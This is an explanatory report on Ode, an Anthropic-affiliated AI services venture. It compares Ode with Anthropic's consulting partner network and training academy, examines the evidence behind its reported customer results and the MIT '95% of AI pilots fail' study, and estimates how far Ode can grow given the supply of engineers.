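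The analyst Luke Morison replies that outside investors pay for the capacity, which is a good answer to who funds several hundred engineers' salaries before the fees arrive. Anthropic reportedly put up only a fifth of Ode's capital, so most of any early loss would fall on the other investors. If Anthropic doesn't control Ode, it would normally report only its share of Ode's profit or loss and leave Ode's wage bill out of its own margins. OpenAI, as the majority owner of its Deployment Company, would normally have to include all of that company's costs.

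Morison's reply doesn't make the work more profitable. Ode has to pay experienced engineers from its fees, and Blackstone and the other investors will want a return. If fixed fees prove too low, Ode will have to raise them, finish projects faster or reuse more software across customers. Anthropic could still gain if Ode barely broke even, because Anthropic also sells the tokens. The investment firms could likewise gain from improvements at the companies they own, but an outside investor such as GIC would depend more on Ode's profits.

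## How does it differ from relying on consulting partners?

Companies could hire outside help with Claude before Ode existed. Accenture, Cognizant and Deloitte became Anthropic's partners in the last three months of 2025, and PwC and KPMG followed, according to Channel Dive. In March 2026, two months before it announced the venture, Anthropic brought such firms together in the Claude Partner Network.

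### How the Claude Partner Network works

The network's members put Claude to work for their own clients. They include global consulting firms, systems integrators (which connect software from several suppliers to a customer's existing systems) and small AI specialists. Anthropic committed $100 million to train them, give them technical support and share the cost of marketing. In June it added tiers, which Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) defines mainly by three counts:

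| Tier | Active certified people | Customers running Claude in production | Published customer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered (entry level) | A commitment to reach 10 | – | – |
| Select | 10 | 2 in the past 12 months | 1 |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across at least three regions | 15 |

To count as active, a person must hold a current Anthropic certificate and have used Claude in the past 90 days. Anthropic checks each firm's numbers every quarter and publishes them in a directory where customers can look for help. CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives* gives the top two tiers different names, Elite and Premier, and lists Accenture, Deloitte and PwC as Elite members.

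A high partner tier shows that a firm has done this work before, but it is weak evidence about the people a customer will get. Deloitte is making Claude available to 470,000 staff, and the 1,000 certificates needed for the top tier would cover about 0.2% of them. A customer should ask which engineers will work on its project and what they have built.

The number of certificates has also grown quickly. Anthropic reported about 10,000 in June, 85,000 in August and 175,000 in October, according to Millward (2026), in *Anthropic’s Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers*. Between August and October, the number of companies with certified staff rose from nearly 2,000 to 46,000. The August figure covered only partner companies, so the October one probably includes customers' employees too. Steve Corfield, who runs Anthropic's partnerships, says the exams are deliberately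 hard, but many people who passed can't have had much time since then to use Claude on real projects.

Besides training, partners get help with sales. Anthropic gives them credit for referring new customers and offers "deal protection", which in the software industry usually means a firm can register a sale it is working on so that another partner doesn't take the credit. Anthropic is also preparing a payment for projects that clearly improve a customer's results. When the network launched, Alex Holt, who heads Accenture's Anthropic business, listed help with selling among its benefits in remarks published by Pulse 2.0.

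Anthropic calls the companies these firms serve "joint customers" but does not say who signs which contract. Usually, the customer has one contract with the consulting firm for the project and another with Anthropic, or with a cloud provider such as Amazon, for Claude. Anthropic's standard terms forbid reselling access to Claude without approval, so a consulting firm can't simply add Claude usage to its own bill. An Ode customer probably has a similar pair of contracts.

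### A partner's project and Ode's

| | Consulting partner | Ode |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Global enterprises for the largest firms; companies of many sizes for the rest | Mainly mid-sized companies |
| Team | From a few specialists to hundreds of people, often with many juniors | A pod of two to five engineers and a product manager, mostly senior |
| Contact with Anthropic's engineers | Technical support through the network; closer contact on some large accounts | Applied AI engineers work on projects |
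| Services | At the largest firms, anything from strategy to running a department for the client | Custom AI systems and, since August, help with using Anthropic's own products |
| Other companies' models | Allowed, and many partners also work with rival suppliers | Allowed, but Claude comes first |

Ode differs most from a firm like Accenture. Even a Select partner in the network must have put two customers' systems into production, so the contrast in the venture's pitch is unfair to the network's members. SiliconANGLE describes that pitch as sending in engineers to rebuild systems, where traditional consultants produce slide decks. Large consulting firms are also hiring for the same role as Ode. Five of them advertised 1,404 jobs for forward deployed engineers in the year to May 2026, while their total job postings fell by about 24%, according to data firm Draup's figures in Free Press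 Journal's *Anthropic Commits $100 Million To Train 10,000 AI Engineers*.

The engineers' seniority is harder for consulting firms to match. A large consulting firm traditionally earns its profit by having a few experienced people supervise many junior ones. A pod has no junior staff, so each engineer has to be able to design and build without much guidance. This helps the pod make decisions quickly but also keeps it small. A pod of six couldn't, for example, retrain a bank's 20,000 employees in 30 countries while installing a new system.

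Ode may be cheaper. Lichtenberg, writing in Fortune, expects it to charge a fraction of what the three best-known strategy firms charge, but gives no prices for Ode or for them. The physician group could afford at most about $790,000. At $250,000 per person a year, a pod of five would cost Ode $625,000 for six months, and engineers as senior as Ode's probably cost more. The group might get a better price from a ten-person firm in the Select tier, provided the firm had done similar work.

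A partner's contact with Anthropic's engineers depends on the account. A Global Premier firm has a joint business plan with Anthropic and named executives responsible for it. Anthropic also places its own engineers with its most strategic customers, many of which also employ large consulting firms. A consultant at such a customer could have more contact with Anthropic's staff than some Ode pods do. A small partner working for a clinic group is more likely to depend on the network's technical support and the public documentation.

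### Why Blackstone chose Fractional AI

According to MarketScale, Blackstone says it used both large consulting firms and small specialists to introduce AI in the companies it owns, and Fractional AI stood out among them. Inc. Russia reports that Blackstone got the idea for Ode because it had found no supplier that could do high-quality work on a large scale. Both reports draw on a TechCrunch article.

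Blackstone, the source of this comparison, has a stake in Ode. It helped found and fund Ode, its companies are among Ode's first customers, and its executive Rodney Zemmel sits on Ode's board. Blackstone has not named the firms it tried or said how many projects each one did, so outsiders cannot check whether Fractional AI had easier assignments than the others. If Blackstone tried a dozen small firms on one or two projects each, luck would also explain part of the best firm's lead.

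There are still reasons to take the account seriously. Blackstone had no stake in Ode when its companies hired these suppliers, and it wanted the companies' projects to succeed. It then bet a large sum on one of the suppliers. Hellman & Friedman had also used Fractional AI in its own companies, so two investors with separate experience of the firm backed the same choice.

But the account supports only half of Blackstone's case. Fractional AI was itself a small specialist, so its record is evidence of quality, but it doesn't show that such a firm can grow without getting worse. Blackstone had failed to solve that problem by hiring suppliers, and buying one doesn't solve it either.

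### Does Ode compete with the partners?

Anthropic says Ode adds capacity because it serves mid-sized companies, while integrators keep the largest enterprises. Ode is also due to join the same network as the integrators. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, said in the joint release published by GIC that the venture would increase the number of skilled firms that can do this work. Lichtenberg, by contrast, wrote that the venture put Anthropic in "direct competition" with the largest consulting firms, and that owning the model gave Anthropic an advantage over them.

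Other suppliers make the same case as Anthropic. Millward (2026) notes in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and Amazon Web Services have all invested in teams of forward deployed engineers and present them as complementary to their partners. A supplier that depends on partners for sales would say this even if it were untrue.

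For the largest firms, Anthropic's account looks mostly right at present. Ode has about 160 people and several dozen customers. EPAM Systems, a partner much smaller than Accenture, had about 1,600 people certified by Anthropic in June and more than 650 large AI programmes under way, according to CRN. Accenture is training 30,000 people on Claude. Ode is too small to take much work from firms of this size now, but it may want to later, since it plans to sell far beyond the companies its investors own, as Parekh reports from the Wall Street Journal.

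Smaller partners have more to worry about. More than 40,000 firms had applied to the network by June, and most must be small, because there are far fewer large consulting firms than that. Many presumably serve mid-sized companies already, but Anthropic's division of the market leaves these firms out.

Casper Studios was one of them. It reached the Select tier in June 2026, and Ode bought it in August. Before the sale, the two firms worked together on several projects. For Sphera, a software company, Ode built a custom tool while Casper automated processes in customer support, consulting and project planning. That fits Anthropic's account, since neither firm replaced the other.

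Ode's purchase of Casper is a weaker example of added capacity. Casper's people already worked with Claude, so Anthropic's customers gained no engineers from the purchase and lost an independent alternative, though Ode's money may let Casper's team hire people it couldn't otherwise have afforded. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months* (2026) calls Ode a bet against consultancies that works by buying them. Fractional AI is a better example, at least from Anthropic's side, because its team had been a partner of OpenAI.

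**Trace3**, a technology services firm in Irvine, California, is still independent of Ode. It announced a partnership with Anthropic in August. Like an Ode project, its offer begins by assessing where Claude would be most valuable to a business. Its chief technology officer, Tony Olzak, told Millward that the firm was moving up Anthropic's partner programme very fast. Funds run by Apollo, which is also an investor in Ode, bought Trace3 in 2025.

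Apollo may believe there is enough work for both Trace3 and Ode, or may want to own whichever does better. Its position shows how the two could compete for a customer, though not that they have. If a manufacturer owned by Apollo wanted help with Claude, Trace3 and Ode would both be natural choices, and Apollo would have a financial interest in each. The manufacturer's managers would do well to ask a third firm for a bid too.

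Anthropic has kept its consulting partners while competing with them. Activant Capital's *Forward Deployed Lock-In* (2026) states that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI expanded its existing partner programme or relied more on firms like Accenture, but Anthropic had launched its partner network in March and added the tiers and the directory about two weeks before the paper was published. Anthropic earns money from tokens whoever builds the system, so it has good reason to support both the venture and its partners.

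How Anthropic treats Ode inside the network matters more to a small partner. Ode is too small for the top tier, so its public rank will understate how close it is to Anthropic. Anthropic has not said whether deal protection applies against Ode. Suppose a ten-person firm spends two months persuading a hospital group to use Claude and registers the sale. If Anthropic's sales staff could then recommend Ode to the hospital group, the firm would have done unpaid marketing for Ode. A rule against this would help small partners more than a general assurance that Ode complements them.

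### The Claude-first rule

Ode describes its approach as "Claude-first", which The Next Web has explained in two different ways. In July it wrote that Ode uses Anthropic's models where it can and rivals' models where it can't. In August it wrote that Ode uses Anthropic's models where they fit and rivals' models where they don't. The difference would matter if, for example, Claude drafted usable authorisation requests for the physician group 70% of the time and a rival model managed 75%. Under the July wording, Ode would use Claude because Claude can do the job, but under the August wording, Ode's engineers could decide that the rival fits better.

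Each extra percentage point of usable drafts saves the group's clerks from redoing 600 requests a year, which would take 200 hours and cost $6,000 at $30 an hour. Five points are worth $30,000 a year, about four times the group's token bill, while a rival at half Claude's price would save it only $3,600. For the retailer that spends $1.2 million a year on tokens, the lower price could easily be worth more than the better drafts.

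Anthropic has a direct interest in the outcome, since it owns part of Ode, lends it engineers and sells the tokens. Ode's interest is weaker because it usually earns the same fixed fee whichever model it uses, but the partners have not said whether Anthropic also rewards it for bringing in business, as it does other members of the network. Blackstone and the other investment firms own many of the customers and would presumably prefer them to have the best model available.

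Familiarity may influence engineers more than money does. Engineers who work with Claude every day, and can ask Anthropic's staff about it, will write better instructions for Claude than for a model they rarely use, so even an honest test could favour Claude. A fair comparison would give the rival model a few days of tuning by someone who knows it well.

The rule also covers finished products. Inc. Russia mentions tools that let employees ask Claude questions in Slack. An engineer can replace the model behind a custom system, but a customer that builds its routines around one of Anthropic's own products can't use another company's model in it. Casper specialised in this kind of work, so the August purchase probably strengthens Ode's preference for Claude.

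Consulting partners also have an incentive to recommend Claude. They move up Anthropic's partner tiers by putting Claude into production, and Anthropic plans rewards that grow with the number of deployments. Many partners also have practices built around Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which gives them reasons to recommend other products. These ties offer limited protection against bias, because all three companies sell Claude through their cloud services. A customer that wants independent advice can ask how many of a firm's recent projects use models other than Claude.

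Fractional AI shows how quickly a supplier's position can change. It had been OpenAI's partner for 11 months, and had helped write OpenAI's guide to evaluation, when the venture bought it in May 2026. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people who knew the terms, reported that Fractional AI would end the partnership. TNW also reported that Fractional AI ended it, while MarketScale wrote only that the partnership ended upon the acquisition. OpenAI had a motive to end it too, since it had launched its own Deployment Company ten days before the purchase and needed an outside firm less.

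Customers who hired Fractional AI for its knowledge of OpenAI's models had no say in this. The Claude-first rule permits Ode to keep maintaining their systems, but Ode's engineers can no longer draw on the partnership. A customer that cares which model it uses should specify the model in its contract, along with a right to leave if the supplier changes owners.

### The Claude Frontier Academy

Anthropic is also teaching other companies' engineers to do this work themselves. On 2 October 2026 it opened the Claude Frontier Academy, backed by a second $100 million on top of its commitment to the Partner Network. Anthropic's *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026) sets a goal of 10,000 "frontier deployed engineers" by the end of 2027. The first groups come from consulting firms (Accenture, Bain, Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey) and from customers such as Morgan Stanley, Novo Nordisk and the Commonwealth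 Bank of Australia.

The academy's first programme follows the way hospitals train doctors:

1. A company nominates one of its best software engineers, who must already have worked with language models and must bring a real Claude project to lead.
2. The engineer spends four days in a classroom with Anthropic's engineers and licensed instructors, working through a simulated project from the choice of a use to the security review and handover.
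3. A graded practical follows, on a scenario the engineer has not seen before. Those who pass become Claude Resident Engineers.
4. For the next 12 weeks, the engineer leads the project at their own company, with support from Anthropic's engineers and the rest of the group.
5. A final assessment decides who earns the full badge. Anthropic expects to award the first ones in early 2027.

Clubic's *Anthropic lance un programme de 100 millions de dollars* gives the length of the classroom stage, and ITPro and Free Press Journal describe the rest. The residency is most like embedded work because the engineer has to get a system running among colleagues who have other priorities. That can require persuading an IT department to give access to a database, a skill an online exam can't test.

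Corfield told Millward that people inside a company know its systems, data and constraints. An engineer from Morgan Stanley therefore starts the residency already knowing what a visiting pod would need weeks to learn, and is still at the bank when a model is retired two years later. Much of what the engineer learns, such as how to choose a use and prepare a security review, would also help with another company's model. Clubic still expects the academy to tie large customers more closely to Claude.

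The benefit is less certain for a consulting firm. Anthropic says its engineers also carry out their projects at "their own organization". If that means an internal project, a consultant could earn the badge without studying another company's business, which is the hardest part of an embedded engineer's job. If client work counts, the residency would be much closer to what Ode does. Geoffroy Pajot, who runs Capgemini's AI partnerships, expects working alongside Anthropic's engineers to improve what his firm delivers, and says clients care more about solved problems than about the number of certificates.

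Residents may get little support. The budget comes to $10,000 per engineer. If 10,000 people each spend 12 weeks in the residency between October 2026 and the end of 2027, an average of about 1,850 will be in it at any one time. Anthropic and OpenAI together had only about 800 forward deployed engineers in November, by Barron's estimate, and Anthropic's share already serve customers. Each Anthropic engineer would have to help many residents, probably for an hour or two a week at most. Anthropic has some experience of teaching on this scale, as about 4,000 people have completed Basecamp, a shorter programme based on the training it gives its own Applied AI staff.

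ChannelNews' *Anthropic veut former 10.000 experts capables d’industrialiser Claude chez les entreprises* reports that Anthropic plans to open the academy to more integrators and specialist firms after the first badges are awarded. As the academy grows, more partners will be able to offer engineers whom Anthropic has trained and tested, which will make one of Ode's selling points less unusual.

The physician group is unlikely to send anyone to the academy. Companies apply through their Anthropic sales team or partner manager, and according to Clubic, the academy currently excludes small businesses and independent developers. Even if the group were eligible, it would need to employ an experienced software engineer who had already built things with language models, and a company with such an engineer might not have needed Ode.

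## What results have been reported, and what do they show?

Figures are public for only two of Ode's several dozen customers, LogicGate and Sphera. Fractional AI also published a result from work it did for Airbyte before the venture existed.

| Customer | Problem | What the engineers built | Reported result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicGate | New customers took about four months to set up | An AI agent that speeds up the setup | 120 days cut to 90 or fewer | Le Fil IA's summary of a report by The Information |
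| Sphera | Time-consuming operational tasks | A custom internal tool (Ode) and automated processes (Casper Studios) | "Bottlenecks" cut by 70% | An Ode statement, reported by Millward |
| Airbyte | Connecting a new data source took a lot of manual work | An assistant that drafts connectors | Hundreds of new connectors since launch | Fractional AI, in Chang's account |

Ode with Anthropic has announced other work without reporting results. In August, for example, it said that its project for PointClickCare was under way but gave no figures.

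### LogicGate

Companies use LogicGate's software to track their risks and the rules they have to follow. New customers first have to set up their own programmes in the software, with help from LogicGate's staff. Ode's agent reportedly cut this onboarding by at least a quarter, and LogicGate, which owns the agent, planned to launch it publicly at the end of November. Ode's July announcement with Anthropic and LogicGate described faster setup as an aim and included no numbers.

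The 120 and 90 days could be averages, targets or one customer's experience. They also measure elapsed time, including days spent waiting for a manager's approval, so LogicGate's staff may have saved much more or much less than a quarter of their working hours. Savings in working hours and elapsed time can differ widely. In Anthropic's *Caylent turns months of migration work into days with Claude Agent SDK*, a cloud consultancy reports moving a database with 90% fewer engineering hours but only 58% faster.

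LogicGate was making other changes in the same months. In April, LogicGate (2026) introduced its own agent for building customers' programmes, and said it cut processes from weeks to days. In May, LogicGate (2026) advertised that users could build a programme in "90 days or less" from templates or with a drag-and-drop tool. If building a programme is similar to onboarding a customer, some customers were already reaching 90 days before Ode's agent was ready, though building one programme may be a smaller job.

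LogicGate (2026) reported that by the end of June it had released seven more agents to early users, and that nearly 90% of the customers it had onboarded that year were using its built-in AI features. Comparing this autumn's onboarding with last year's would mean crediting Ode's agent with all of these changes. Ode may have contributed to some of them, since its chief executive, Taylor, said in July that the two companies had worked together "for a while now".

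### Sphera

Ode claims that the Sphera project reduced bottlenecks from time-intensive operational tasks by 70%. A bottleneck is a step where work piles up because it arrives faster than people can handle it, and it can be measured in several ways.

Suppose a support request waits ten hours for an hour's work. Cutting the wait to three hours, a 70% reduction, would get the customer an answer after four hours instead of eleven, but Sphera's staff would work just as long as before. Cutting the work from 60 minutes to 18 is also a 70% reduction, and it would save labour. A 70% reduction could also mean that Sphera listed ten bottlenecks and removed seven, possibly the smallest.

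The time saved also depends on how long the tasks took originally. If they took two hours of each employee's 40-hour week, a 70% cut would free 1.4 hours, or 3.5% of the week. Ode's statement, as Millward reports it, omits the original time, the period covered and who measured the change. It also gives one figure for the whole project, so the effect of Ode's tool can't be separated from that of Casper's automations.

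### Airbyte and Fractional AI's other early work

Chang wrote that users had built hundreds of connectors since the launch of Fractional AI's assistant for Airbyte. That suggests people found the product useful, but some of them would have built their connectors anyway. Users also have to correct by hand whatever the assistant misses in its drafts, according to the product's documentation, Airbyte's *AI Assist*. A better measure than the number of connectors would be the hours a user needs to finish a working one with and without the assistant.

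Unlike the public accounts of LogicGate and Sphera, though, Chang's explains how the engineers checked accuracy.

A profile of Fractional AI by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for people in the field, also lists voice agents and content moderation among its projects. Fractional AI did this work before it joined the venture and before its partnership with OpenAI ended. Its early projects are evidence of its engineers' skill, but they provide little evidence about Claude and none about working with Anthropic's staff. The detailed savings in the receipts guide it wrote with OpenAI are not a real result, because the company in the guide is fictional.

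### Selection and credit

None of the three results includes a comparison with similar teams that carried on without the new system. The companies involved also helped decide which results became public, and that selection can make ordinary variation look like success.

Suppose Ode had finished 20 projects and none had any effect. Measures such as onboarding time still drift from year to year, typically by about 15% in either direction. On average, the best of the 20 projects would then show an improvement of about 28% and the second best 21%. LogicGate's reported improvement of 25% falls between the two. Drift of that size would almost never produce a 70% improvement, but a supplier that chooses its measure after finishing the work can pick whichever one improved most.

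The figures also don't show what Anthropic's engineers added. The LogicGate announcement credits Anthropic's models and quotes only the chief executives of Ode and LogicGate. The account of Sphera names Ode and Casper. Caylent, the consultancy in Anthropic's database example, reported large savings using Claude without Ode, so large savings are not specific to Ode's way of working.

### The MIT study

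Ode's business is based on the assumption that companies fail to profit from AI mainly because they implement it badly. The usual evidence is the claim that 95% of companies have seen no return, which Barron's repeated in the November 2026 article carried by Mint.

The claim comes from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from NANDA, a project at MIT that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. They distinguished general chatbots from tools built for a particular task:

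| Stage | General-purpose models | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% appears to be every organisation outside the table's last cell. Rob Wiblin, in a 2026 video for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that most of those companies had never tried a task-specific tool. Of the 20% that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. The summary's statement that 95% of organisations got "zero return" also does not account for the 40% that had put general-purpose models into use.

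A further problem is that Challapally and colleagues define success in two ways. Beside the table's figures, they count a tool as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. In their appendix, success means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who noted that a project can miss the first, stricter standard and still bring some return. Wiblin calls that standard very high. It was also subjective, since it relied on people's impressions rather than financial accounts.

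The sample was also small. Wiblin estimates that the 5% represents two or three of the 52 organisations. If it was three, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin's own figure of a quarter is just as uncertain, because it would rest on about ten pilots. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%.

### Outside partners and internal teams

In the finding most favourable to Ode, projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. Challapally and colleagues warn that the partners may not have caused the difference, since companies that hire them may be better at buying technology or more willing to take risks.

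A more basic problem is that the figures, 66% for partners and 33% for internal teams, may be each method's share of the successes and not its success rate. The chart is headed "% of Deployments", and the two figures add up to almost exactly 100%. If only a quarter of all pilots succeeded, partners and internal teams can't both have done better than a quarter by the same measure. Two successes with partners and one without would produce the same figures. To calculate a success rate, the researchers would need to know how many projects of each kind companies had started, and they say they lack precise data on that.

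They also had too little data on projects where a company's own team builds a tool with a supplier, and some of Ode's projects are probably of this kind.

### Is implementation the obstacle?

Challapally and colleagues only partly support the idea that companies need more engineers. They write that the main barrier is "not infrastructure, regulation, or talent" but that most AI tools don't remember feedback or adapt to a company's work. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) instead described this "learning gap" as people and organisations not knowing how to use the tools. Fortune's version better suits a company that sells expertise. The original report also has a commercial slant, since it recommends the kind of agent systems its authors were developing.

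Still, according to the report, many failures came from tools that fitted badly with daily work, a problem engineers on site could fix. When the researchers asked what held projects back, people most often named unwillingness to adopt new tools, then concern about the quality of the model's output. Ode addresses the unwillingness by helping with training and rollout. Better models address the concern about quality, and Wiblin notes that the pilots ran on models from 2024, so some projects that failed then would probably succeed now even if they were implemented no better.

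Later evidence on returns is mixed, partly because researchers ask different questions. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) cites an October 2025 Wharton report which found that 75% of enterprises were already getting a positive return from generative AI. A company whose staff save an hour a week with a chatbot could count as a success in Wharton's report and as one of the 95% of failures in MIT's.

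There is less evidence for 2026. Barron's wrote in November that AI had yet to meaningfully boost corporate profits in the vast majority of cases, but the only survey it cited was MIT's, which was by then 16 months old. Barron's also reported that OpenAI's revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. That shows businesses are buying more, but they may be doing so because AI is already benefiting them or because they expect it to.

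Individual companies do predict savings. One LogicGate customer, with four people managing more than 2,200 suppliers, estimated in June that LogicGate's new agents would save at least 2,000 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. That would be a big change for the team, but in a company of 2,000 people it is 0.05% of the workforce, too little to notice in the annual profit. Profits could stay flat despite many useful projects, so we can't tell from Barron's observation or the customers' estimates whether engineers or better models make the difference.

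### A fair test

A trial could separate the two by giving similar sites the same model, with and without engineers. Suppose the physician group assigned its clinics at random to three groups, all of which started at 20 minutes per prior authorisation request. The results here are invented:

| Clinics | What they receive | Minutes per request after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Nothing new | 19 |
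| Claude only | Claude, ready-made connectors and standard training | 15 |
| Claude and a pod | The same, plus Ode's engineers | 11 |

A before-and-after comparison of the clinics with a pod would show a 45% cut in time per request, from 20 minutes to 11. Of those nine minutes, one would have been saved anyway, four came from Claude with ordinary support, and four came from the engineers. Across 60,000 requests a year, the engineers' four minutes add up to 4,000 hours, worth $120,000 at $30 an hour. The group could then pay Ode up to about $360,000 and recover the fee within three years, which is less than half the earlier limit of $790,000. The limit would be somewhat higher if the Claude-only clinics had spent a lot of their own staff's time on setup.

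All the clinics would have to use the same version of Claude throughout. Someone other than Ode should record the results, using measures everyone agreed on beforehand, including refusals and the time spent correcting mistakes. The group would also have to keep the pod's software out of the other clinics for six months, which its managers might resent if the software worked well. A fourth set of clinics could have a pod with no access to Anthropic's staff, to show what Anthropic's engineers contribute.

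The number of clinics needed depends on how much their results vary. If the typical variation within each group were four minutes, 17 clinics per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a four-minute difference between two groups. Detecting a two-minute difference would take about 64 per group.

Such a trial would test only one pod, which might be unusually good or bad. Blackstone could learn more by drawing lots among the companies it owns that want Ode's help. The winners would get a pod first, and the others would start with Claude and ordinary support. Blackstone would need many companies because they differ more than clinics do. At least six of its companies were Ode customers in November.

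Ode could run a much cheaper test on its finished systems by putting the physician group's 500 test cases through Claude with a page of plain instructions, then through the system its pod built, using the same model and records. If the plain version produced usable drafts 60% of the time and the pod's system 70%, the engineering would have added ten percentage points, or about 2,000 hours a year. This wouldn't measure whether the clerks use the system, or what the engineers did to persuade them. But a run costs about $60 in tokens, so Ode could afford to test every project and publish the results, including those for projects that went badly.

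## Can the model grow when experienced engineers are scarce?

Ode has few people to carry out its projects. It had roughly 100 engineers when it launched in July, according to TNW. The latest public headcount is about 160 people, a figure The Wall Street Journal reported in August and PYMNTS and Parekh both repeat.

Comparing the two numbers may overstate Ode's growth between those dates. The first counts engineers, while the second may also include product managers, salespeople and executives. The Journal's article came out the day after Ode announced it was buying Casper Studios, so its number may include Casper's staff.

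### How many projects Ode can finish

Ode's job advertisements give enough information for a rough estimate of its capacity. A typical engineer ships two or three products a year, and a pod has two to five engineers, so:

products per year = engineers × products per engineer ÷ engineers per pod

| Engineers | Pods of five, two products a year | Pods of three, 2.5 products a year | Pods of two, three products a year |
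|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 64 | 133 | 240 |
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 150 |

With 160 engineers, Ode could finish between 64 and 240 products a year. This assumes that everyone on the team is an engineer, works only on customer projects, handles one project at a time and spends no time maintaining earlier systems. None of these assumptions is likely to be quite true, so the row for 100 engineers may be closer to reality.

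The company's record also points to the lower half of the range. Ode with Anthropic tells applicants that it has shipped "30+ AI products", which presumably includes Fractional AI's work since 2024. Finishing even 64 in a year would be about twice that total.

The partners have not said how many mid-sized companies they hope to serve. But community banks are one of their three examples, and the United States has roughly 4,000 of them. Ode would need about 30 years to do one project for each bank at 133 projects a year, or almost 17 years at 240.

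Taylor's financial goals would also require many more engineers. He and Siegel want to build a business worth more than $100 billion, according to Recall's summary of their TechCrunch interview. If investors paid ten times annual revenue, a generous price for a services firm, Ode would need $10 billion of revenue. At $3 million a project, Ode would have to complete about 3,300 projects a year, which would take 4,000 engineers in pods of three. If the average fee were $1 million, Ode would need 12,000 engineers.

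Ode could instead pick projects that are worth more. Its founders say a team of four could have a $100 million effect on a business. Parekh, summarising the Journal, gives a possible example at Chamberlain, the garage-door company, where Ode's engineers are helping to build a "digital doorman" service that sends package alerts and recognises familiar faces. Chamberlain forecasts annual revenue of $500 million from that line by 2030, up from the $160 million at most that it projected before Ode's involvement. Much of that revenue would depend on Chamberlain's cameras and marketing. A community bank has few projects of that size, so this strategy would lead Ode away from many of the customers it was set up to serve.

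### The market for these engineers

In a Mint article, Barron's counted roughly 800 forward deployed engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-November 2026, most of whom had joined within the past year. The count relies on LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions, so it can miss engineers who use another title and include people with the title who do different work. Even so, 4,000 engineers would be about five times that total.

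Demand for FDEs has risen sharply. Lightcast found about 200 US job advertisements for them in 2023, a similar number in 2024, about 1,200 in 2025 and 7,300 in the first nine months of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic*. The monthly average rose from about 100 in 2025 to about 800 in 2026.

The early figures are uncertain. IT Brew's *Will 2026 be the year of the forward-deployed engineer?* (2025), also using Lightcast data, reported that postings quintupled in 2024, but TechRadar reported that they were flat that year. The recent surge is better established because LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* reports a similar rise, from about 300 listings to more than 5,000 in a year.

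Pay is better evidence that engineers are scarce than the number of job advertisements. Three of the four largest advertisers are the consulting firms Deloitte, Accenture and KPMG, and some of their postings may be consulting jobs with a new title. The median advertised salary for FDEs was more than $188,000, compared with roughly $145,000 for other software engineers, according to Fore. Part of the 30% difference may reflect greater experience, but Lightcast's Elena Magrini told CNBC that wages had grown sharply, which suggests employers are competing for a limited number of people.

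Some of those competitors are far larger than Ode. Microsoft's Frontier Company has 6,000 people, according to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*. Amazon Web Services says it has thousands of deployment staff, and it sends pods of five or six engineers to customers for about 45 days at a time (Quartz, 2026). Both can reassign existing employees to this work, whereas Ode has to bring in nearly everyone through hiring or acquisitions. In November, The Information reported that private equity firms and AI laboratories were still working out how to find enough engineers for their joint ventures.

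### Hiring founders and whole teams

More than half of Ode's engineers have founded startups, and a Blackstone executive described the team as special forces rather than an army. According to TechCrunch, Ode looks for experienced generalists and former founders instead of AI researchers, and teaches them to build AI systems on the job. This gives it more candidates, since few engineers have already deployed several AI products.

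Ode also recruits existing teams of two to five engineers. It interviews each team's members on the same day, makes any offers at the same time and tries to assign them to the same first project. One such team came from Fabius, a startup that had spent three years automating sales work with AI. Its members already knew how to work together and with customers, which usually takes a new pod time to learn.

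Doubling a staff of 160 this way would take 40 teams of four. Every member also has to meet roughly the same standard as an individual applicant. If each had an independent 30% chance of passing, all four would pass less than 1% of the time. Good engineers tend to work together, so the share of teams that pass is probably higher, but many teams will have a member Ode doesn't want.

New engineers also need experienced colleagues. If half of each pod had to be people who had already finished a project at Ode, the company could at most double in the four to six months a project takes. That is fast enough in theory, but it would leave every experienced engineer training newcomers all the time. Taylor and Siegel acknowledge a daily tension between growing rapidly and maintaining quality.

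Pay may be another problem. Gergely argued in May in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that people hired by the laboratories' standalone companies would probably not receive shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, and so would not share in the gains if their work greatly increased sales of Claude. Ode's advertisement for teams mentions a competitive salary and a retirement plan but no shares, though Ode may offer its own. Anthropic's stock market listing in November gave its employees' shares a public price, so candidates can more easily compare pay at the two companies.

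Gergely also expects experienced developers to see the role as a step down into consulting, and estimates that a similar job at Google involves only about 25% coding. Ode promises staff engineers 75% coding, which should make the role more attractive to people who like to build. The advertisement quotes a Fabius founder who was surprised by how much autonomy the team kept.

Ode could hire recent graduates, as consulting firms traditionally do. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, recommends these jobs to students. But a graduate would fill one of the three places in a pod, and Ode uses its engineers' seniority as a selling point. The Claude Frontier Academy will also add trained engineers, but mostly at other companies.

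### Buying other firms

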